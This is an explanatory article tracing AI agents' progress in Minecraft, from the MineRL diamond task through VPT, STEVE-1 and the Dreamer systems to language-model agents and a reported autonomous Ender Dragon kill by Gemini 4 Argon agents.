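# Gemini 4 Argon's Ender Dragon Kill in the History of AI Minecraft Agents

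## What beating Minecraft involves

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running its Gemini 4 Argon model had killed the Ender Dragon, the final boss of Minecraft. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions, step by step, to pursue a goal. These four started with no items in a newly generated world and took 27 hours and 14 minutes, without human input. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time AI agents had autonomously completed the game from start to finish.

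Minecraft, which the Swedish studio Mojang released in 2011, has sold over 425 million copies. It sets no compulsory goal, and many players only explore its landscape of cubic blocks and turn the blocks into tools, shelters and machines. By convention, players count killing the Ender Dragon as "beating" the game. The design gives this some support, because the dragon's death opens a portal and the closing credits roll when a player steps through it. *Tutorial:Complete main adventure*, a page of the players' wiki, says that the game has no true end but that players generally accept the kill as completion. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the kill the most significant achievement for a new player and adds that plenty of people skip it. The goal appeals to researchers because a program can check whether the dragon is dead, whereas judging something like a well-built house is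 a matter of taste.

### From bare hands to the dragon

The route to the dragon runs through three worlds, or dimensions, and Faldor and colleagues divide it into thirteen steps. Most of these steps are impossible, or nearly so, without completing the one before.

The route begins in the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests, hills and caves. A player can harvest wood by hand, but stone broken by hand drops nothing. The player therefore cuts logs, turns them into planks, and makes sticks, a crafting table (the workbench for larger items) and then a wooden pickaxe. With this pickaxe the player mines stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which a wooden one cannot, and the furnace smelts the ore into metal. The player uses the iron to make armour, weapons and two tools that the rest of the route depends on, a bucket and a flint and steel.

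The bucket is for building the portal to the second dimension, the Nether. The portal is an upright frame of at least ten blocks of obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets a pool of lava. Players need a diamond pickaxe to collect obsidian, but with a bucket they can form the frame in place by pouring lava where each block belongs and letting water run over it. Lighting the finished frame with the flint and steel opens the portal.

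The Nether is mostly lava, and the player has to find a fortress there. Fortresses hold blazes, flying monsters that throw fire and sometimes drop a blaze rod when killed, which the player grinds into powder. No other creature drops these rods and no trader sells them, so a player who cannot find a fortress, or cannot survive in one, cannot progress. The second ingredient is the ender pearl, which players can get in several ways. Endermen, tall creatures that teleport and attack anyone who looks at them, drop pearls when they die, and players can also trade with villagers or barter gold with the Nether's piglins. *meet blaze*, an article on the game's official site, explains that the powder and pearl combine to make an Eye of Ender, which both finds and activates the portal to the third dimension.

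That portal is in a stronghold deep underground. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, so a player who throws from two places can locate it from where the two flight paths cross. The wiki page *Eye of Ender* notes that a throw may break the eye and that the portal takes up to twelve eyes, since some sockets may already be filled. Making twelve eyes takes twelve pearls and six blaze rods, and the player needs extra eyes to throw. Without eyes, a player would have to dig blindly through a practically endless world, and could not activate the portal even after finding a stronghold by luck.

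The portal leads to the End, a group of islands floating in a void, where the dragon lives. Ten end crystals on top of obsidian pillars heal the dragon, so a player who leaves them standing usually can't do lasting damage. The player can leave the End only by killing the dragon, which opens the way home, or by dying.

Players can shorten or skip some of these steps. A village chest may contain iron, and a ruined portal supplies part of the obsidian. A skilled player can even leave the crystals intact, because beds explode when someone tries to sleep in them in the End, and fewer than seven well-placed beds can kill the dragon before it has time to heal. Under the ordinary rules, however, every player needs blaze rods.

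Players can also lose progress by dying, which the four Gemini agents did 605 times. Players who die reappear at their bed, or at their starting point if they have none, and everything they carried drops where they died. The items vanish after five minutes, so dying with a full set of eyes of ender can set them back hours.

### The diamond task

For years researchers aimed for a much easier goal, a single diamond. The standard version came from MineRL, a project led from Carnegie Mellon University that turned Minecraft into a test environment for learning programs. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which the agent started at a random spot with no items and had to get a diamond. An attempt ended when the agent got the diamond, died, or reached 18,000 frames, which is fifteen minutes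 of play. Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than the game's other ores, and the agent must make a sequence of tools before it can mine them, so one that presses buttons at random will almost never get a diamond. The organisers therefore gave small rewards for the items along the way and released over 60 million recorded moments of human play for the agents to learn from.

The organisers also made the contest hard on purpose. Most entrants used some reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error with a numerical reward for success, and it normally requires an enormous amount of play. The rules allowed only eight million frames, or roughly 110 hours, and the organisers retrained each finalist's system from scratch with textures it had never seen. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement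 Learning*, counted 662 submissions. None obtained a diamond, though the best team reached the second-to-last prerequisite.

The competition's first diamonds came in 2021, after the organisers added a track with almost no restrictions. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, report that the winner of this track found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts. The winning team chose twenty useful actions by hand, designed a more elaborate reward, and trained its agent on 2.5 billion frames, about four years of continuous play. The runners-up wrote nearly all of their agent's behaviour by hand and used a learned program only for chopping trees; the agent got a diamond in a tenth of its runs. Under the strict rules, the best entry averaged 77 points. An attempt that ends with a furnace and a stone pickaxe scores 99, so the typical run did not get past stone tools. The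 2021 diamonds owe a good deal to human design and to the lifting of the training limit.

The diamond task and the route to the dragon involve the same steps up to the iron pickaxe. After that, the diamond player digs down, while the dragon player needs obsidian and fire to open a Nether portal, for which diamonds are helpful but not essential. The diamond task tests none of the later steps toward the dragon. It takes place entirely in the Overworld, and although monsters can kill the agent, the agent doesn't have to defeat any. The task also doesn't test recovery from death, because death ends the attempt, or require the agent to sustain a plan for more than 15 minutes. The Gemini run gives a rough idea of how much this leaves out. The team had diamonds and a lit Nether portal within two hours, and spent the remaining 25 hours on what the diamond task doesn't cover.

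MineDojo, a platform that Fan and colleagues published in 2022, added the Nether and the End to the Overworld, the only dimension that MineRL natively supported. It offered more than 3,000 tasks, including the old diamond task. In a special task called "Playthrough", the agent starts barehanded in a new world and must defeat the Ender Dragon. Fan and colleagues listed this among their "moonshot goals" and expected it to take hundreds of thousands of steps, compared with the 18,000 that MineRL had allowed.

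Their own experiments show why. They trained agents on twelve short tasks, using a reward derived from YouTube videos of the game, and the better version won about four in five of its fights with spiders but none against an Enderman. Agents trained on a hand-written reward beat the Enderman 0.3 per cent of the time. These experiments tested one training method with small networks, so they are little evidence of what other methods could have done in 2022. But players usually get pearls from Endermen, so an agent that cannot beat one would struggle to get the pearls it needs midway through the chain.

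Collecting a diamond remained the target for some time after that. In April 2025, news came that Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system, had learned to collect diamonds without being shown how to play. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who had worked on an earlier diamond-finding program, called the result a major step forward. He also named the dragon as an even bigger target, eighteen months before DeepMind's report.

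### How an agent is connected to the game

Minecraft agents can face very different problems depending on how they interface with the game. There are three main types of interface.

The first interface is the one human players use, a screen with a keyboard and mouse. Many times a second, the agent receives an image and returns key presses and mouse movements. To mine iron, it has to recognise the speckled blocks, walk up to them without falling into a hole, point the crosshair and hold down the mouse button until the block breaks.

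In the second arrangement, the agent works through a program library, a set of ready-made functions that its own code can call. This is usually Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft player. It gives the agent its exact position, its health and the names of the blocks around it, including blocks hidden from human players behind solid rock. The agent can also call functions for basic actions such as digging, placing, crafting and attacking. The agent therefore largely avoids the problems of seeing and aiming, but it must still decide what to do, in what order, and how to respond when something goes wrong. The Gemini agents played this way.

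The third arrangement supplies high-level commands. Each command runs a program that a person has already written for a whole job, and the agent only picks the job from a list. Faldor and colleagues mention an earlier dragon kill, from September 2026, in which a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 37 such commands.

Real systems do not always fit one arrangement. MineRL's agents saw a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, as in the first arrangement, but they also received a list of their possessions and could craft an item with a single command, where a human has to move the ingredients about in a window. Mineflayer's pathfinding plugin, a human-written add-on that plans and walks routes around obstacles, is also hard to classify. It makes "go to these coordinates" a single instruction, which looks more like a high-level command than a basic action. The Gemini agents had this plugin.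 The name of the interface therefore only partly shows which parts of the job a person had already done for a given result.

### Seed and difficulty

Two settings change the task just as much. The first is the seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world. The same seed in the same version of the game always gives the same map, so an agent that knows the seed, or whose makers have explored it, can go straight to the fortress and the stronghold. Speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible, therefore keep separate records for random and chosen seeds. The record is 6 minutes 39 seconds on a random seed and 1 minute 29 seconds on a seed the runner has picked and practised. Some of that gap comes from rehearsal, which is only possible on a known map.

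Minecraft has four difficulty levels: Peaceful, Easy, Normal and Hard. Monsters attack on every level except Peaceful and do more damage at each higher level. Hunger can kill a player on Hard but not on Easy. Peaceful is the gentlest setting for gathering wood and iron, but blazes, the only source of blaze rods, do not appear on it. *Tutorial:Complete main adventure* therefore describes finishing the game on this setting as extremely difficult. The Gemini agents played on Easy, in a randomly generated world.

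### How long people take

Faldor and colleagues give two human completion times for comparison. The median time for Minecraft's main story on HowLongToBeat, a website where players log how long a game took them, is 45 hours, and the random-seed speedrun record is under seven minutes.

Neither figure is a fair comparison. The 45 hours come from players who chose to report a time, and presumably include a good deal of building and exploring unrelated to reaching the dragon. The record belongs to a specialist who discards worlds until a promising one turns up, and the recorded time excludes the discarded worlds. The agents' run took 27 hours, which is between the two figures, but four agents were playing, so their combined playing time was about 109 hours.

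## Agents that learned to play from video

An agent that plays Minecraft through the screen, keyboard and mouse has the most to learn, but also the most examples, because players have posted an enormous number of gameplay videos. In video pretraining, a network first learns general habits of play from a large number of these videos, and researchers then train it further towards a particular goal.

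Online videos show what the player saw but not which keys the player pressed. Researchers therefore can't use them directly for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded examples of play. A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action, so each example has to pair a picture with an action. Language models don't face this problem because the text itself contains the next word, as OpenAI notes in its announcement of Video PreTraining (VPT), its 2022 system for Minecraft.

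### Recovering the key presses

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, estimate that recording enough players directly would have cost millions of dollars. They instead paid contractors to play a much smaller amount of Minecraft while a program recorded the screen and every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which action the player took at each moment.

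Inferring actions from recorded video is easier than playing because the inverse dynamics model can look ahead. If the inventory window appears in the next frame, the player has almost certainly just pressed the inventory key. A policy has only the frames up to the present, so it must predict what a player would want to do next. The policy estimates p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ), the probability of an action at time t given the frames so far, while the inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | o₁…o_T), where T is the end of the clip. Baker and colleagues used clips of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and kept only the labels for the middle 64, so nearly every labelled frame had some video on both sides. On the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

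The model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) trained inverse dynamics models on two other games and warn that overall accuracy can mask failures on rare actions. Opening the inventory is a rare action in Minecraft, and an agent can't craft without it. Baker and colleagues ran a more telling check by testing whether policies trained on the labels learned to craft. The policies learned no crafting when the inverse dynamics model had trained on less than 10 hours of recordings. They improved quickly up to 100 hours and hardly at all after that. The labels were evidently good enough, and about $2,000 worth of recorded play would have been sufficient to produce them.

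### What copying achieved

The researchers next searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Many of the videos had a logo or the player's face over the picture, or showed a version of the game in which players don't have to gather their own materials. The researchers trained a filter on 8,800 hand-labelled images to remove such segments, which left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play. They used the inverse dynamics model to label all of it, then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the labelled video for nine days, using 720 graphics processors.

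Copying players literally also made early versions of the policy idle too often. Players press nothing about 35 per cent of the time, while they wait or think, but these versions did nothing up to 95 per cent of the time, so the researchers had to delete idle frames from the training data.

The finished policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and eat them. It also learned to "pillar jump", or climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. But it got no further along the route to the dragon than the crafting table, so it never obtained diamonds or a diamond pickaxe. Even crafting tables were rare. In hour-long games it made 0.19 on average, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44 an hour.

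### Why a copied policy stalls

Part of the problem is that an agent can look competent at each step of a long task and still fail at the whole task most of the time. If a task has twenty steps, each depending on the one before, and the agent succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, that would rise to about 82 per cent.

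The calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make the next step harder. That is too optimistic for a cloned policy, which has trained on the situations human players get into. A small mistake can put it somewhere players rarely go, such as the bottom of a pit with no blocks in hand, where it has few examples to copy and is likely to make another mistake. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process, usually called compounding errors, in robots.

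In the worst case, one error by the policy spoils every step that follows. If the policy errs with a small probability ε at each of H steps, about a fraction εH of its attempts will contain an error, and the first error spoils half the task on average. The expected loss is therefore roughly εH²/2 steps, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that this quadratic growth is unavoidable for some tasks. Minecraft may not be one of them. Foster and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the right measure of error during training can remove the extra loss, at least where actions are discrete, as key presses are. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that this solution does not work for the continuous movements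 of a robot.

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent gets only one try at each step, which underestimates an agent that can detect a failure and try again. If every step allows one independent second attempt, the success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of completing all twenty rises from 36 to 95 per cent. Most failures in Minecraft allow another attempt. A cloned policy makes poor use of these chances because it was not trained to keep track of a goal, such as making a pickaxe, or to check whether it has reached it.

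Apart from errors, the policy also stalled because it copied what people in videos typically do, and much of that is wandering and building. Baker and colleagues trained it further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house, many of whom began by making tools. The policy then made 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and made wooden and stone tools for the first time. The further training was still pure copying, so the choice of examples must have caused part of the original weakness.

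### Practice with rewards

To get to diamonds, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises for rewards. Practice helps with compounding errors because the agent trains in the situations its own mistakes produce. The rewards also give the agent a goal.

The agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within a ten-minute game, starting with nothing. To save computing power, the researchers used a smaller policy of 248 million parameters. They rewarded each item along the way and gave more for later ones, from an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs to four points for an iron pickaxe and eight for a diamond pickaxe. These rewards could still encourage mistakes, because the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, which leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for its stone pickaxe.

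The result depended heavily on where the practice started:

- A network with no video training never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that chose at random whether to attack would manage it about once in 2⁶⁰ tries, a number with nineteen digits.
- A policy cloned from the videos learned everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but not how to smelt the ore.
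- A policy that had also trained on videos of the first minutes of new games made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games. It collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent.

Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent, so the best agent was slightly ahead of them on diamonds and well behind on the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. It was the first program to make a diamond pickaxe, but it had practised for about 1.4 million games. That is more than 230,000 hours, over three times as much play as the videos contained.

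The agent also had to avoid forgetting skills it would need later. Smelting, for example, earns no reward until the agent has ore and a furnace, and by then training for the earlier rewards may have erased the skill. Baker and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the policy's choices diverged from those of the original cloned policy, and gradually weakened it during training. Without the penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Copying had evidently given the policy fragments of later skills that it could not yet use but that made the later stages learnable.

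### Giving the policy instructions

VPT's policy could not be directed with text instructions. In a side experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a version on the captions of narrated videos, so that a sentence such as "I'm going to collect seeds" would steer it. The agent collected more seeds when given that sentence, but the steering was weak. When the researchers asked for a wooden pickaxe and the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would.

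In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) spent about $60 on computing to train a VPT policy to follow short written instructions. They used MineCLIP, the network behind the video-based reward in the MineDojo experiments, which converts text and short game clips into lists of numbers that are similar when the text matches the clip. They picked later moments at random from recordings of play and treated the clip at each moment as the goal of the actions that led up to it. A recording that ended with a felled tree, for example, became a training example for felling trees, without anyone having to write a description. A second, small network learned to convert a written instruction into the numbers for a suitable clip, using 2,000 hand-labelled examples and some automatically generated ones.

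The policy still tended to play as usual regardless of its instructions. So at every step, the researchers computed its scores for each possible action twice, once with the goal and once without, and amplified the difference. It then collected fifteen times as much wood when asked for wood.

STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, such as digging a hole or chopping a tree, but it struggled with tasks that had two parts. Given the goal of a tower, it almost never built one. When the researchers planned the steps for it, telling it first to gather dirt and then to build, it succeeded half the time. The same method raised its success at making planks from near zero to 70 per cent. It could not get diamonds or build houses, partly because the goals in training lay at most ten seconds ahead. It could also interpret a demonstration too loosely, punching whatever animal was nearest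 after seeing a clip of someone punching a cow.

### Later work from the screen

Both systems are now well behind the best agents of their kind. The labelling method spread beyond Minecraft. *Pixels to Play* (2025) and *D2E* (2025) applied it to many games, and *Watch and Learn* (2025) applied it to ordinary computer use. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays many 3D games from the screen, and Faldor and colleagues note that its tests included Minecraft.

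*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares HiSTEVE with two earlier agents, VPT and STEVE-1, on twenty short tasks in mining, fighting, crafting and smelting. The earlier agents each average 10 per cent, and HiSTEVE scores 85 per cent. HiSTEVE also uses the keyboard and mouse, but it has two levels. A language model picks the next short task, and a second network carries it out. The software around them checks the screen to see whether the task is finished, and retries or changes the plan if it is not. HiSTEVE can make an iron pickaxe starting from nothing. On fourteen longer tasks, its success rate ranges from 14 to 43 per cent, depending on the type of task.

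In their experiments, reinforcement learning raised the score on short tasks from 65 to 81 per cent, but success on the long tasks stayed at 14 per cent. With the short-task network held fixed, checking and replanning raised long-task success to 25 per cent, from 11 per cent when the agent simply moved on after a set time. The test covered only fourteen tasks, but the result suggests that recovering from failures can matter more than having fewer of them.

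*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, which needs no recorded key presses. One network generates a video of what an expert would see next, and an inverse dynamics model chooses the keys to make it happen. The inverse dynamics model chooses at random at first, then trains on which keys produced which result. The first network keeps generating the same next event, such as a block breaking, until a chance variation succeeds. After 140 hours of practice, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent of hour-long games. It received no reward, but a hand-written rule determined which item it pursued next.

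A version of Mirror given recorded key presses but no practice found diamonds in 5.5 per cent of games, against 0.7 per cent for Dreamer 4, which also learns from video. VPT found them in almost 20 per cent, but after a very large amount of rewarded practice. The version of Mirror that taught itself found none. Ryu and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes that lead the agent into situations human players rarely encounter. They say the video network, which has only a few hours of human play for each late stage, can't show the agent how to recover.

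## Agents that learned from reward and reached diamonds

An agent can also learn to play by reinforcement learning alone, without copying anyone. This only works if the agent earns some rewards by accident early on. If it almost never does, training has little to reinforce, which researchers call the sparse-reward problem.

A reward for diamonds alone would be extremely sparse, because random play almost never produces even a log. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) calculates the odds of breaking wood for an agent that picks at random from 25 actions. Assuming the agent must hold the mouse button down for 400 steps, the chance is (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. With the VPT researchers' figure of 60 steps, it would still be about 10⁻⁸⁴.

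### How DreamerV3 learns

The paper, published in Nature in April 2025, presents DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The researchers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Danijar Hafner told Scientific American that they built DreamerV3 without the diamond task in mind.

The main part of DreamerV3 is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, so that the agent can practise inside its predictions. The other two parts are the policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. All three train together in a repeating cycle:

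1. The policy plays 64 copies of the game at once, and the software stores the pictures, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on the stored play. It compresses each picture into a short code and predicts the next code from the earlier codes and actions. Training narrows the gap between the predicted code and the code of the picture that actually came next. The world model must also rebuild each picture from its code, which stops it from making prediction easy by throwing information away. It learns to predict rewards and the end of the game as well.
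3. The policy practises inside the world model. Starting from a stored moment, it picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting code and reward, and this continues for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of play. The game itself does not run.
4. The critic estimates the rewards that would follow those 16 steps. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

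The policy learns to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward loses 0.3 per cent of its value for every step of delay and half its value about every 12 seconds.

A world model helps with sparse rewards because it learns from every picture, most of which come with no reward. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by switching off parts of the learning signal, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the pictures and much less on predicting rewards. A world model also lets the agent learn more from rare successes. Once the agent has smelted an iron ingot, the policy can practise many possible continuations from that moment in the world model, although the agent still has to come across its first ingot in the real game.

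This practice happens only during training. When DreamerV3 plays the game, the policy picks each action directly, without looking ahead.

### Twelve rewards and faster blocks

Each game began in a new random world with no items and ended when the agent died or after 30 minutes. The agent earned one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The researchers took this list from the MineRL competition. They also subtracted a hundredth of a point for each heart of health the agent lost and added the same amount for each one it regained.

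DreamerV3's interface was simpler than a human player's. It had MineRL's small picture, list of possessions and one-step crafting, and it showed health and hunger as numbers. The researchers also sped up block breaking so that a block broke within a few steps, arguing that learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. Their argument is reasonable, but the change removed an obstacle that the agent could not have overcome by trial and error. VPT had overcome it by copying people, so faster block breaking replaced something that human examples had supplied.

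The researchers trained ten agents, and all ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each agent's training run took nine days on one graphics processor and, because 64 games ran at once, contained about 58 days of play. Scientific American mistakenly reports that a first diamond takes around nine days of continuous play. On the web page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues show a first diamond found after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, which would be less than three days into training at a steady pace.

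Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, not counting the time they spent learning the game. The agent's 17 days include all of its learning, starting with how to walk.

Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 rarely found diamonds. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives the rate as 0.4 per cent of games. The average score was 9.1 points out of 12, so the agent typically got about as far as making a furnace.

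### Are rewards for each step a form of teaching?

In *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught* (suddenlybananas, 2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, some commenters objected that the twelve rewards amounted to human guidance. One argued that rewarding every necessary step teaches the agent how to get a diamond. Another wrote that reinforcement learning is "99.9% about engineering the environment and rewards".

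Hafner replied in the same discussion that one point for each of twelve items is still a sparse reward and leaves the agent a lot to discover. He added that the agent can't raise its score by repeating a step, because each item earns a point only once per world.

Hafner's reply is convincing about how to carry out each step. The rewards do not indicate that ore lies underground, or that an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, since only the first ingot earns a point. The rewards were also not enough by themselves. The researchers gave the same rewards and controls to three established learning algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO. The best of these got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none ever found a diamond.

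The critics have a stronger case about which steps to take. Minecraft has over 350 crafting recipes, and the reward list covers the few that lead to a diamond. An experienced player needs about 24,000 steps to reach a diamond. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away is multiplied by 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³¹. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore be worth practically nothing to the agent at the start of the game. The intermediate rewards give it goals it can reach much sooner. DreamerV3 did learn without human data, because no recording of human play entered its training, but these rewards make it an overstatement to say that it learned "without being taught."

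To learn the route to the dragon in this way, an agent would need a longer list of rewarded items, such as blaze rods and ender pearls. It would also have to reach each new step by chance before learning from it, and half-hour games would leave little time for that.

### Dreamer 4: practice without playing

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of recordings of human play, and it first played Minecraft when they tested it. They had robots in mind, because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world can be slow and unsafe.

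The recordings cover 2,541 hours of play by the contractors OpenAI had hired for VPT. They include the players' key presses and mouse movements, and a log of events such as mining iron ore. Hafner and colleagues held back a tenth for checking and trained on the rest in three phases.

In the first phase, the world model learns to predict the next picture from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier pictures and actions. In the second, the researchers add a policy and a reward predictor. The policy learns by behavioural cloning, copying the contractors' actions on 20 named tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a furnace. The reward predictor learns to recognise when a task is complete. In the third phase, the policy is trained by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from recorded moments and using rewards from the reward predictor. A penalty keeps it close to the cloned policy,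 much as in VPT's training.

The practice is only useful if the world model is accurate, because a policy can learn tricks in a faulty model that don't work in the real game. A world model trained mostly on clips of successful play might predict success too often, so the researchers trained the model's predictions on clips drawn evenly from all the recordings.

A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model, using a keyboard and mouse, while it generated the pictures. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft world model tested. Dreamer 4's model still made mistakes, and inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed over time.

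### How practice compared with copying

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. Each game began in a random world with no items, and the agent had to craft with the mouse as a human does. They compared it with VPT before its rewarded practice and with three other cloned policies. The first learned from the recordings alone; the second started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images; and the third started from Dreamer 4's world model. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

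| Item | VPT, cloned from online video | Cloned from recordings alone | Cloned, starting from Gemma 3 | Cloned, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
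| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Dreamer 4 is the policy in the fourth column after practising inside the world model, so the last two columns show the effect of practice. Practice made almost no difference up to the stone pickaxe, where copying already worked well. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29 per cent and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to about 13. One would expect this if practice reduces compounding errors.

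Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of the 1,000 games, or 0.7 per cent, and the cloned policies found none. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be half or double that. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 games, usually with most of the hour left, but only about one in forty of those games led to a diamond. This may be partly because it remembers less than ten seconds and so can't keep track of where it has already dug.

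Hafner and colleagues count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found online when they say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. VPT's policy trained on the roughly 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28. The comparison is also uneven because VPT had to play without instructions, whereas a hand-written sequence of 25 tasks guided Dreamer 4 from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds.

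With task instructions, a policy cloned from the same world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of games, up from 0.1 per cent without them. This was a bigger gain than the one from practice. The task sequence also guided the agent more directly than DreamerV3's rewards did, because it set the agent's next goal during the test.

### How much of the video needs recorded actions

Dreamer 4's diamond agent had the players' recorded actions for all of its training video. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained world models on all the video but with the actions for only part of it. They scored how closely each model's predicted pictures matched the real ones, with 0 per cent for a model trained with no actions and 100 per cent for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, about 4 per cent of the total, the model scored 85 per cent on one measure of picture quality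 and 100 per cent on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 per cent. A world model can evidently learn most of what it needs from video alone.

In another test, the researchers trained a world model on video from all three dimensions but gave it actions only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, which are on the route to the dragon, it still scored 76 and 80 per cent on the same two measures. This result shows that the model could predict the effects of key presses in those dimensions, but not that an agent could play in them. None of Dreamer 4's 20 tasks requires leaving the Overworld.

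### What each system did first

VPT and entrants in the 2021 MineRL competition found diamonds before either system did. Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". "From scratch" means that its networks began untrained, and a curriculum is a planned series of training tasks, usually from easy to hard.

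The 2021 competition winner complicates this claim because it also trained on its own play, about 25 times as much as DreamerV3. In the 2023 version of the paper, Hafner and colleagues write that earlier approaches needed either human data or "domain-specific heuristics", meaning rules designed for one task. The 2021 winner's elaborate reward fits that description. DreamerV3 used a simpler reward and default settings, but it also relied on choices people made specifically for Minecraft, including the twelve rewards and the faster block breaking.

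Dreamer 4 is claimed to be the first agent to obtain diamonds "purely from offline data, without environment interaction", meaning that it learned from a fixed set of recordings and never practiced in the real game. Those recordings show people playing, so Dreamer 4 does not meet DreamerV3's condition of using no human data. DreamerV3 learned from about 1,400 hours of its own play, so it was not trained offline.

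## Language models that write and store skills

The agents in the previous two sections choose an action many times a second. A language model can instead write a short program, which a bot runs in the game. The model receives the result or error as text and uses it to write the next program. Researchers call this "code as action" because each program counts as one action.

VPT's policy had to break even a single log one attack action at a time, while a program needs only one line, such as `mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 1)`. The function behind that line finds the tree, walks to it and keeps hitting until the block breaks. Programs can also contain conditions and call one another, and a person can read them.

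A language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge about Minecraft, learned from text, that DreamerV3 had to discover by playing. It can write a plausible program for smelting iron without first smelting some by chance, which largely removes the sparse-reward problem. However, the agent can do only what its functions allow, and it learns about the world only from the returned text.

### How Voyager works

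Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent of this kind from Mineflayer and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that could not yet take images as input. They told it to "discover as many diverse things as possible" rather than giving it a final goal. The agent learns without changing GPT-4's parameters. It keeps what it learns as working programs in a skill library and can call them again.

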